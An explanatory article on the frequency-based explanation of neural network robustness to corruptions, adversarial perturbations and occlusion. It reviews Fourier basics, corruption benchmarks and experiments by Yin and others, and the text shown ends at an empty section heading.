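# Frequency explanations of neural network robustness, and why they fail for occlusion

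## Frequencies, corruptions and occlusion: the basic ideas

A neural network that classifies photographs can do well on clean pictures and badly on the same pictures with noise, blur or fog added. Researchers call a network robust to a kind of damage if it loses little accuracy under it. Since 2019, some researchers have tried to explain robustness through frequencies, the slow and fast variations that add up to an image or any other signal. According to this frequency account, how much accuracy a network loses depends on which frequencies the damage changes and which frequencies the network is sensitive to. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed the account for photographs, and others have since extended it to time series, graphs and moving skeletons. The account has trouble with occlusion, the hiding of part of the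 input. *Fourier Analysis on Robustness of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto, 2023) found that it could not explain why networks that recognise human actions fail when a body part is missing.

### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform takes a list of $N$ numbers and returns $N$ coefficients, which give the waves that make up the list:

$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

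The index $k$ is the number of cycles a wave completes over the length of the list. The inverse transform adds the waves up and returns the original numbers, so the transform loses no information.

The list 6, 2, 2, 2 has the coefficient 12 at $k=0$, which is the sum of its entries. The coefficient is $6-2i-2+2i=4$ at $k=1$ and $6-2+2-2=4$ at $k=2$. The coefficient at $k=3$, also 4, is the mirror image of the one at $k=1$, and the two together describe a single wave. The list is therefore the sum of a constant 3, a slow wave (2, 0, −2, 0) and a fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1) that changes sign at every step.

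Coefficients are complex numbers, with a size and an angle. The size is the amplitude, which gives the strength of the wave. The angle is the phase, which gives the position of its peaks. Moving the 6 one place along shows the difference:

| List | $X_0$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Amplitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12, 4, 4, 4 |
| 2, 6, 2, 2 | 12 | −4*i* | −4 | 4*i* | 12, 4, 4, 4 |

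The amplitude spectrum, meaning all the amplitudes without the phases, is the same for both lists, so you can't tell from it where the large value is.

The squares of the four values add up to 48, and the squares of the four amplitudes add up to 192, which is 48 times the length of the list. The same relation holds for every list (Parseval's theorem), so we can describe what share of a signal's energy is at each frequency.

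Filtering means deleting some coefficients and then inverting the transform. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves. For example, removing the coefficient at $k=2$ turns the list 6, 2, 2, 2 into 5, 3, 1, 3, so the sudden jump becomes a slope. A high-pass filter that keeps only that coefficient gives 1, −1, 1, −1.

For an image the sum runs over rows and columns:

$$X_{u,v}=\sum_{m}\sum_{n}x_{m,n}\,e^{-2\pi i(um/M+vn/N)}$$

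In an image, each wave is a pattern of stripes with a spacing and a direction. A patch of four pixels with 9, 7 in the top row and 5, 3 in the bottom row has an average of 6, a left-right component of 1, a top-bottom component of 2 and no checkerboard component. Charts of image spectra usually put the lowest frequencies in the middle. Yin and colleagues low-pass filter an image by keeping a centred square of this spectrum and setting everything outside it to zero.

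### What the frequencies of a photograph look like

A heavily low-passed photograph shows soft patches of light and colour, enough to tell sky from ground. The high-pass version shows fine outlines, hair, grass and camera grain on a flat background. A sharp edge needs both low and high frequencies because it contains waves of every spacing. There is no agreed border between the bands. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) cut at 25% and 80% of the maximum frequency in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, while Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" only relative to the spectrum of ordinary photographs.

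Networks can classify images from either low or high frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was above 30% on low-frequency pictures that looked like globs of colour and above 50% on high-frequency pictures that people can hardly see, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The two bands hold very unequal amounts of energy. In a lecture abstract in *AVA Virtual Spring Meeting 29th March 2021* (2021), George Mather credits Geoffrey Burton and Ian Moorhead with the 1987 finding that amplitude in natural scenes halves with each doubling of frequency. This is an average. An exponent of 1 would mean exact halving, and *Nature in motion* gives a typical range of 0.8 to 1.6. Individual scenes vary more widely, and *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure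 in natural environments* reports slopes from −0.20 to −1.74 in one of the eye's light channels.

Under the halving rule, energy falls as $1/f^2$, because it is proportional to the square of amplitude. The number of waves between a frequency $f$ and its double grows as $f^2$. These cancel, so every doubling of frequency holds about the same energy. An image 256 pixels wide has seven doublings, from 1 to 128 cycles, and five of them lie at or below 32 cycles. Roughly 70% of the energy (leaving out the average brightness) is therefore in the lowest quarter of the frequency range, which contains only about a sixteenth of the waves. Random pixel noise has equal energy in every wave on average, so only about 6% of its energy is there. This is why researchers call noise a high-frequency corruption even though its spectrum is flat.

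The spectrum falls steeply with frequency because nearby pixels mostly belong to the same object or surface and so tend to be similar. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese, 2012) analyses this for artificial scenes made by dropping circles of random brightness on top of one another. If the diameters follow a power law, with many small circles and few large ones, so does the spectrum. Making the circles transparent only multiplies the spectrum by a constant. Earlier simulations had shown that occlusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for power-law spectra. So scenes of opaque and transparent objects can have amplitude spectra of the same shape, although they look quite different.

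Much of what people recognise in a picture depends on phase. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* describes how scrambling the phases while keeping the amplitudes scatters local structures across the whole image. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the amplitudes and phases of two classes of medical image. Viewers' visual after-effects followed the phases, but this is unsurprising because the two classes already had similar amplitudes.

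### Common corruptions and mean corruption error

Common corruptions are forms of damage that nobody has designed to fool a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned them into a standard test. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation pictures:

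- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The rules discourage training on the test corruptions. None of the 15 test corruptions deletes a region of the picture, though snow and frost cover parts of it. Spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens, appears only among four extra corruptions meant for validation. The benchmarks on which researchers developed the frequency account therefore hardly tested occlusion.

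The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet, and average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

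This is multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7. Most of that gain came from better accuracy overall. A relative version of the score counts only the rise in error above the error on clean pictures, and ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on that version, slightly worse than AlexNet.

Scores on the benchmark have improved a lot since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for a seven-billion-parameter model with a simple linear classifier on top of its features. But common corruptions still reduce the accuracy of large models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur lowers the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, by 9.4%.

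mCE scores are not comparable if they use different reference networks. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of Tamil handwriting, divides by the errors of a network called VGG16-BN, while Yin and colleagues divide by those of their own network trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Three ways to train

Standard training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average error on clean examples as small as possible. With $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, the problem is

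$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

for pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Flipping and cropping the pictures still counts as standard, as neither aims at robustness.

Training with Gaussian noise means adding a random number to every pixel before the network receives the picture. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Yin and colleagues drew a new noise strength at each step, from 0 to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and from 0 to 0.4 for ImageNet.

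Adversarial training replaces random noise with the worst change of limited size:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is too hard to find exactly. A common approximation, projected gradient descent, changes the input in small steps that each raise the loss, and pulls the total change $\delta$ back within the limit $\epsilon$ whenever it goes over. Tanaka and colleagues use the same method for skeletons.

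Both methods lower accuracy on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues measured 96.3% after standard training, 93.7% with Gaussian noise and 87.3% after adversarial training. On corrupted pictures, whether adversarial training helps depends on the metric. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81%, but its mCE was 108, worse than the standard network's 100, because mCE divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error. Under impulse noise, adversarial training raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, which cut a large error by about a third. Under changed brightness it lowered accuracy by only 8 points, but the standard network made so few mistakes there that the error rose to two and a half times what it had been.

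### Occlusion

Occlusion hides or deletes a connected part of the input. For example, a lamp post may stand in front of a car, a pasted black square may cover part of a photograph, or a motion sensor may lose track of an arm. In skeleton data, part occlusion sets the coordinates of one body part to zero.

Zylberberg and colleagues' artificial scenes supply a convenient formula. When a new circle of brightness $b$ and transparency $a$ lands on a picture, each pixel $I$ beneath it becomes

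$$I\to(1-a)\,b+a\,I$$

and all other pixels keep their values. For an opaque circle $a=0$, and nothing of the old pixel remains. Gaussian noise works the other way round: it adds something to every pixel, and every pixel keeps a trace of its old value, which a network may recover by averaging over neighbours. With occlusion most of the picture is perfect and one place is empty, so the harm depends on what was there. Setting the first number in 6, 2, 2, 2 to zero destroys the only feature of the list, whereas setting the third to zero leaves the 6 in plain view.

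### The frequency account as a testable claim

The first input to the frequency account is the spectrum of the corruption. Subtract the clean picture from the corrupted one, transform the difference, and average the amplitudes over many pictures: $A_C(u,v)=\mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{F}(C(x)-x)_{u,v}|$, where $C(x)$ is the corrupted picture and $\mathcal{F}$ the Fourier transform. By this measure fog and reduced contrast lie mostly at low frequencies, and noise reaches much further into the high ones. The second input is the network's sensitivity $S_f(u,v)$, for instance its error rate when its inputs receive one added wave at a time at fixed strength (a chart of these rates is a Fourier heat map). The output is a prediction of harm. Yin and colleagues argued from charts and fitted lines and did not commit themselves to one formula, but a simple version would be that the harm grows with

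$$\sum_{u,v}A_C(u,v)^2\,S_f(u,v)$$

In this form, the account can be tested. If it is right, two corruptions with the same amplitude spectrum should do about the same harm to a given network, and a network that becomes less sensitive to the frequencies in a corruption should suffer less from it. The sum also omits phase, so it can only work where the position of the damage doesn't matter. Yin and colleagues offered the idea as an explanation of many, but not all, of the trade-offs between corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists it alongside rival explanations based on networks' preference for texture over shape and on the thickness of the boundary between classes.

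### Spectral bias is something else

Networks tend to learn smooth, slowly varying functions early in training and more complicated ones later. This tendency is called spectral bias, or the frequency principle, and it is easy to confuse with the frequency account. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) separate the two by distinguishing image frequency, which is how fast brightness changes from pixel to pixel within one picture, from function frequency, which is how fast the network's output changes as one picture turns gradually into another. To measure function frequency, they blended pairs of test pictures in 50 to 100 steps and took the Fourier transform of the network's outputs across those steps.

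A function can have a low function frequency but use only high image frequencies, or the reverse. A function that multiplies a picture by a checkerboard pattern and adds up the result is linear, about as smooth as a function can be, but it responds only to the highest image frequency. A function that swings rapidly between two answers as average brightness rises has a high function frequency, but it uses only image frequency zero.

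In trained networks, the smoothness of a network's functions is somewhat connected to the image frequencies it responds to. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks most readily learn functions of the low image frequencies common in photographs. When Chang and colleagues made the internal functions of a CLIP model smoother, its sensitivity to high image frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33 on their scale, while its sensitivity to low ones barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22. The shift was less regular in a larger model of the same family.

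## Adding frequencies and corruptions to the inputs of image classifiers

The frequency account began with a finding by Nicolas Ford and colleagues that Gaussian-noise training and adversarial training make CIFAR-10 networks better at classifying noisy images and many blurred ones, but worse on images with fog or reduced contrast. In one of their tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast reduction from 86% to 55%. Yin and colleagues suspected that both methods make a network ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones. Such a network would do well on noise and badly on fog, which mostly changes the low frequencies.

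### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added single waves to its inputs. Let $U_{i,j}$ be an image that contains one wave, with frequency $(i,j)$, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. The altered picture is

$$\widetilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ is the strength and $r$ is either $1$ or $-1$, drawn at random. In colour pictures each channel receives its wave independently. The sensitivity at $(i,j)$ is the network's error rate over $n$ test pictures:

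$$S_f(i,j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(\widetilde X^{(m)}_{i,j})\neq y^{(m)}\big]$$

The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Repeating this for every frequency gives the Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

The same step can be applied to a list of four numbers, such as 6, 2, 2, 2. The fastest wave of unit size is ½(1, −1, 1, −1). Adding it at strength 2 gives 7, 1, 3, 1, and subtracting it gives 5, 3, 1, 3. The subtraction happens to remove the list's own fast wave, so an added wave can either strengthen or cancel a wave already in the input. The random sign averages over these two cases. Changing the sign only swaps the wave's peaks and troughs, so a heat map samples only two phases per frequency.

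For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used 1,000 test images and waves of strength 4. Spread over 32 by 32 pixels, a wave of that strength changes pixel values by up to about 0.18 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, they used the whole validation set and waves of strength 15.7, which change pixel values by up to about 0.10, and they charted only the central 63 by 63 frequencies.

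The network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian-noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies, but they also shrank the small range of low frequencies where the network made few errors. On ImageNet, Gaussian-noise training had the same two effects.

Part of the standard network's apparent sensitivity to high frequencies in the heat map may come from using waves of the same strength at every frequency. Photographs contain far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, so a wave of strength 4 may be a modest addition to a picture's low frequencies but many times larger than anything the picture contains at high frequencies.

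In a second test, Yin and colleagues replaced the single waves with Gaussian noise, which they filtered to a band of frequencies, rescaled to a fixed strength of 8, and added to CIFAR-10 test pictures. When the noise contained only the nine lowest frequencies, which complete at most one cycle across the picture, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two. When the noise contained only high frequencies, the standard network made far more errors than the others. This is good evidence that the two training methods shift a network's sensitivity towards low frequencies, but it doesn't yet show that the shift explains what happens under real corruptions.

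### The high-frequency share of a corruption

To connect the heat maps with the benchmark, Yin and colleagues gave each corruption a number. They took the change that the corruption makes to a picture, $C(X)-X$, passed it through a high-pass filter $H$, and computed what share of its energy was left:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

They averaged this over all test pictures and all five severities. The filter keeps a square 27 frequencies wide, centred on the highest frequency, from a spectrum 32 wide. This is 71% of all waves, so evenly spread noise scores about 0.71, while a corruption made only of slow variations scores close to 0. The filter uses a generous definition of "high", which includes any wave that completes at least about three cycles both across and down the picture. Fine stripes that are exactly vertical count as low-frequency because they don't vary down the picture.

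Blur scores high on this measure because the share describes the change to the picture, and blurring removes fine detail. The blurred picture itself consists mostly of low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues then compared six CIFAR-10 networks. One had standard training, one was trained with Gaussian noise, and one had adversarial training. Two were trained and tested on filtered pictures, one with a low-pass filter of width 15 and the other with a high-pass filter of width 31. The sixth was trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of picture transformations that an automatic search had chosen for accuracy on clean pictures. The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over the five severities.

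| | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass | High-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 | 36 | 86 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 54 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 47 | 76 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 | 65 | 88 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 91 | 75 | 92 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 72 | 85 |
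| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 62 | 71 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 87 | 79 | 89 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 | 93 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 95 |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 144 | 64 |

The main pattern fits the account. Gaussian-noise training raised accuracy under impulse noise from 54% to 83%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% under fog and from 82% to 57% under reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues plotted the change in accuracy against the high-frequency share, and the fitted lines sloped upwards for Gaussian-noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass filter. On ImageNet, training with noise similarly raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70%, but lowered it from 57% to 47% under fog and from 44% to 36% under reduced contrast.

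But the table has several exceptions to the fitted line. All the blurs remove fine detail, so a network that relies less on fine detail ought to do better on all of them. Gaussian-noise training helped a lot with glass blur and somewhat with Gaussian blur, but it did nothing for defocus blur and lowered accuracy on motion blur by almost four points. The networks with Gaussian-noise and adversarial training have similar heat maps and nearly the same accuracy under fog, but under reduced contrast one scores 57% and the other 77%, a gap that is hard to explain by frequency.

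### Filters in front of the network

Training with noise may change many things about a network besides the frequencies it uses. Filtering the network's inputs is a cleaner intervention because it directly controls which frequencies are available. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog and contrast but raised it on noise and every type of blur. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on everything, by about 2 points on fog and 18 on impulse noise.

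The ImageNet results for the high-pass filter are more striking. Its width was 223 out of 224, so it removed only the average brightness and the exactly horizontal or vertical stripes, which make up less than 1% of the waves. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about one point. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% under fog and from 44% to 49% under reduced contrast, but fell from 45% to 40% under Gaussian noise. Noise training produces the opposite trade-off. The removed stripes range from the slowest to the finest, but the slow ones hold most of the energy in both fog and photographs.

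Experiments with filters can't separate two effects, though. A high-pass filter changes what the network learns to use, and it also removes some of the fog from the test image before the network receives it.

One of the low-pass results is unexpected under the simple account. On ImageNet, the low-pass filter kept a square 45 frequencies wide, or about 4% of the waves, and so removed about 96% of the energy of Gaussian noise. Yet accuracy under that noise rose only from 45% to 49%. The network with the filter scored 71% on clean pictures, so the remaining noise still lowered its accuracy by 22 points. Noise training, which removes nothing from the picture, reached 70% under the same noise. A network restricted to low frequencies apparently becomes very sensitive to changes in those frequencies, whereas a network trained with noise learns to tolerate it in some way that involves more than ignoring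 high frequencies.

### AutoAugment and training on many changes

If each kind of training pushes a network towards one end of the spectrum, a mixture might avoid the trade-off. Yin and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, after removing its brightness and contrast transformations because the benchmark contains those corruptions. It gave the best overall result, with a mean corruption error of 64, compared with 100 for standard training. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, reaching 95% on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy only on zoom blur, from 37% to 34%.

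AutoAugment's heat map on ImageNet has the largest area of low error around the centre. But the network does worse than the standard one at some frequencies, and Yin and colleagues warned that a benchmark with different corruptions might reveal those weaknesses.

Training on a variety of corruptions also has limits. In another experiment they trained networks on all the corruptions but one, at a given severity, and tested them on the one left out. This raised accuracy on impulse noise from 54% to 90%. On fog it raised accuracy from 90.0% to 90.6%, although the training included reduced contrast, which has a similar spectrum. Accuracy on brightness fell slightly.

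### The fog-noise test

So far the training damage had been high-frequency or mixed. If frequencies were all that mattered, training on low-frequency damage should protect a network against fog. To check this, Yin and colleagues built a noise with the spectrum of fog. They measured the typical strength $\sigma_{i,j}$ of the fog corruption at each frequency and added up waves of random strength:

$$\sum_{i,j}\epsilon_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad \epsilon_{i,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

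The result matches fog frequency by frequency, on average. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with this "fog noise" and tested it on the benchmark's actual fog:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Training with fog noise made the network less accurate at every severity of fog and doubled its error at severity 5. The gap in accuracy grows from 5 points in the lightest fog to 28 in the thickest, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain it.

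Yin and colleagues' explanation is that most of the information in a photograph is at low frequencies, so a network can easily learn to ignore the high frequencies but needs the low ones. This plausibly explains why low-frequency training has drawbacks, but it leaves one finding unexplained. The heat map of the network trained on fog noise shows that it had become *less* sensitive to added low-frequency waves. By the formula in the previous section, which multiplies a corruption's energy at each frequency by the network's sensitivity there, the harm from fog should have gone down.

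The likeliest culprit is what the matching left out. In fog noise the waves are independent of one another and of the picture. Natural low-frequency damage is usually more orderly. Take reduced contrast, where each pixel $X$ moves towards the mean brightness $\mu$ and becomes $\mu+c(X-\mu)$, with $c$ less than 1. The change is

$$C(X)-X=-(1-c)(X-\mu)$$

which is a faint negative of the picture itself. Every wave in it is exactly out of step with the same wave in the picture, so the whole picture weakens at once. Noise with the same amplitudes strengthens some waves and weakens others. A network can learn to cope with the second kind of change without ever having met the first. A later section takes up why equal spectra can do unequal harm when part of the input is missing.

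The test shows that matching the average spectrum in training is not enough to protect a network, and that a better heat map at the relevant frequencies can coincide with worse accuracy. But it compared two ways of training on one corruption, not how much fog and fog noise harm the same network, so it doesn't directly show whether corruptions with equal spectra do equal harm.

Training on low-frequency corruptions can improve robustness if the corruption is suitable. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned a network on changes of contrast, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. Errors under fog, frost and changed brightness fell, and the error on clean pictures stayed at 11.8%. This supports the idea that training helps with corruptions of similar frequency, and it suggests that fog noise failed because of its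 randomness. But the same training also reduced errors under some kinds of noise, which the spectra gave no reason to expect, and increased errors under blur. When they fine-tuned on Gaussian noise and blur instead, the average error over the 15 corruptions fell from 40.9% to 32.5%, but errors on clean pictures and low-frequency corruptions rose, which is the familiar trade-off.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, raised a different objection to the fog-noise result. They attribute to Yin and colleagues the general claim that training on low-frequency perturbations does not make a network robust to those frequencies. But in their own experiments, networks trained against attacks at one frequency withstood attacks at that frequency, including when it was low. The heat map of the fog-noise network shows much the same thing. The two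 groups agree that a network can learn to resist low-frequency waves, but this resistance didn't help the fog-noise network against fog.

### Adversarial perturbations are not simply high-frequency

Unlike common corruptions, which are accidental, an attack can be designed to target particular frequencies. For a time, many researchers thought that adversarial perturbations were high-frequency noise. If so, blurring or JPEG compression would have been an easy defence, because removing the high frequencies would also remove the attack. According to Maiya and colleagues, the belief arose because people can't see the perturbations, which made it seem natural to place them in the fine detail, and because defences based on blur and JPEG had some early success, mostly in experiments on CIFAR-10.

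Yin and colleagues attacked every test image with projected gradient descent and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. For the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the perturbations' energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies. They therefore had a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does, but much of their energy was at lower frequencies. For the adversarially trained network, the energy was mostly at low frequencies, similar to the spectrum of ordinary images.

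Removing the high frequencies does not stop an attacker, who can use the other frequencies. The heat map of the standard network shows errors at nearly every frequency, even with unoptimised waves. An attacker hardly needs to optimise, since adding certain single waves at strength 24 reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 10%, and people could still recognise the pictures. This attack requires no knowledge of the network's parameters.

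Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the most thorough form of the defence by training ImageNet networks from scratch on low-passed pictures. One network, given only frequencies up to 10, classified 52.0% of the filtered pictures correctly. An attack restricted to those frequencies reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, while a standard network kept 31.1% under the same attack. The network trained without high frequencies was therefore easier to fool, which agrees with the fragility of the low-passed networks under ordinary noise. They also found that low-frequency attacks disturb the features a standard network draws from high frequencies, while high-frequency attacks barely affect its low-frequency features.

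Some evidence points the other way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, made adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 pictures and then applied a low-pass filter to them. Standard convolutional networks got none of the pictures right without the filter and about 40% right with the best choice of filter. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to filter out middle and high frequencies. But the attack targeted the network without the filter. Someone who knew about the filter could include it in the attack and look for a perturbation that passes through it. Also, 40% is far below what these networks achieve on clean pictures.

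The spectrum of the perturbations also varies with the dataset. Maiya and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a real-valued relative of the Fourier transform, to measure how strongly a network's top score responds to a perturbation at each frequency. On CIFAR-10, networks responded mostly to high frequencies after standard training and to low ones after adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version with lower resolution, they responded mostly to low and middle frequencies even after standard training, and adversarial training only concentrated the response further. Attacks restricted to one frequency at a time showed the same pattern. Shrinking the ImageNet images did not change this pattern, so resolution does not explain the difference between the datasets.

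This objection matters for the frequency account because the claim that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from high to low frequencies rests largely on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained network in their ImageNet comparison. Their ImageNet evidence for the trade-off comes from training with Gaussian noise, which the objection does not affect.

Maiya and colleagues found the same pattern in two types of network, so they attributed the difference to the data alone. But both types were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture. Vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and combine information from all of them, behave differently. When Chen and colleagues attacked three vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the low and middle frequencies of the perturbations alone caused much of the damage. The convolutional networks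 classified the low frequencies of an adversarial picture nearly as well as those of a clean one.

The frequencies of adversarial perturbations also depend on the method of attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters a picture's compressed code inside an image generator instead of its pixels, and the resulting perturbations have frequencies close to zero. Attacks that alter pixels directly produce a wider range of frequencies. In 2019, Yin and colleagues called the statistics of adversarial perturbations ill-defined because they depend on how the attacker makes the perturbations. A measured spectrum therefore reflects the dataset, the network and the attack together.

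### Does the trade-off persist in newer networks?

The trade-off between noise and fog still appears on CIFAR-10-C. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports one model that is more accurate than the baseline under Gaussian noise (63% against 45%) but less accurate under fog (65% against 71%) and reduced contrast (50% against 54%). Its accuracy under Gaussian blur is almost the same as the baseline's.

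Vision transformers give a different result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, trained small ones on 100 ImageNet classes with DINOv2, a method that learns from pictures without labels. In one version they added Gaussian noise to a random square patch of each training picture. A simple classifier on top of the finished network then gave these accuracies:

| | Without patch noise | With patch noise |
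|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 21.7% | 48.7% |
| Impulse noise | 17.3% | 44.9% |
| Fog | 38.4% | 40.2% |
| Contrast | 45.8% | 47.8% |
| Frost | 36.6% | 40.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| Defocus blur | 33.8% | 32.7% |
| Snow | 30.2% | 28.8% |

Accuracy more than doubled under noise, improved slightly under fog and contrast, and fell slightly under blur and snow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues still describe the network as biased towards low frequencies because of its gains under noise, but the other half of the expected pattern, lower accuracy under fog and contrast, is missing. This may be because the noise is added in patches, which leave most of each training picture clean, so training doesn't force the network to ignore fine detail everywhere. If so, the trade-off results from a particular way of adding noise and is not a necessary consequence of robustness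 to noise.

Training on shrunken pictures first and moving to full size for the last quarter produced a weak version of the trade-off. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.2% on contrast and from 47.1% to 48.2% on fog, but fell from 32.1% to 29.6% on Gaussian noise. Combining this schedule with patch noise raised accuracy under noise to 57.5% and kept the gains on fog and contrast. The heat map of the combined network shows fewer errors at low and very high frequencies but more in a band between the middle and the high end, a loss of robustness that barely shows in the benchmark results. On a larger transformer and all of ImageNet, the combined method only matched ordinary training on corrupted pictures, with an average error of 56.7% against 56.5%, though it needed less than half the computation.

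Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. The strongest blur training raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 65% to 75%. Training on either corruption barely changed accuracy on the other or on clean pictures.

Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption and noise a high-frequency one, which makes the lack of transfer between them unsurprising. But by Yin and colleagues' measure, both corruptions change mostly high frequencies, so training on one should help with the other, as training on noise did for Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10. The result therefore counts against the frequency account under its original definitions. However, the fine-tuning was brief, and longer fine-tuning might have had wider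 effects. The experiment also didn't include fog or reduced contrast, so it can't settle whether the trade-off exists in these networks.

For vision transformers, the direct evidence on fog and contrast comes from experiments with patch noise, where the trade-off does not appear. It is also absent in the skeleton models of Tanaka and colleagues. Neither transformer experiment used the original method of adding noise to every pixel throughout training.

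Noise robustness can also depend on factors unrelated to a preference for certain frequencies. According to *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), CLIP transformers are unusually vulnerable to Gaussian noise because of the constants that rescale pixel values before they enter the network. Replacing these constants with another common set made the models more robust. Someone who saw only the accuracies might well have attributed the weakness to reliance on fine detail.

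The kind of image matters at least as much as the kind of network. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify tissue samples, fabrics, types of ground and other images in which texture matters more than outline. These networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies. Fog at its mildest setting reduced their accuracy by as much as 70% but barely affected a CIFAR-10 network. Mild Gaussian blur made little difference to the texture networks. The frequency account correctly predicts which corruption hurts which network here, and the networks needed no special training to show the effect.

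Şirin and colleagues then deleted the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test pictures, and accuracy under fog recovered by up to 40%. As with the filters on ImageNet, some of the recovery may come from deleting the fog itself, because they added it before filtering. The results for blur are easier to interpret, because deleting low frequencies doesn't remove the effects of blur. On some tasks the networks now did better on blurred pictures, because they had learned more useful features. On others they did worse, because blur damages the fine detail they had come to depend on.

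## Measuring which frequencies models rely on, and whether that predicts robustness

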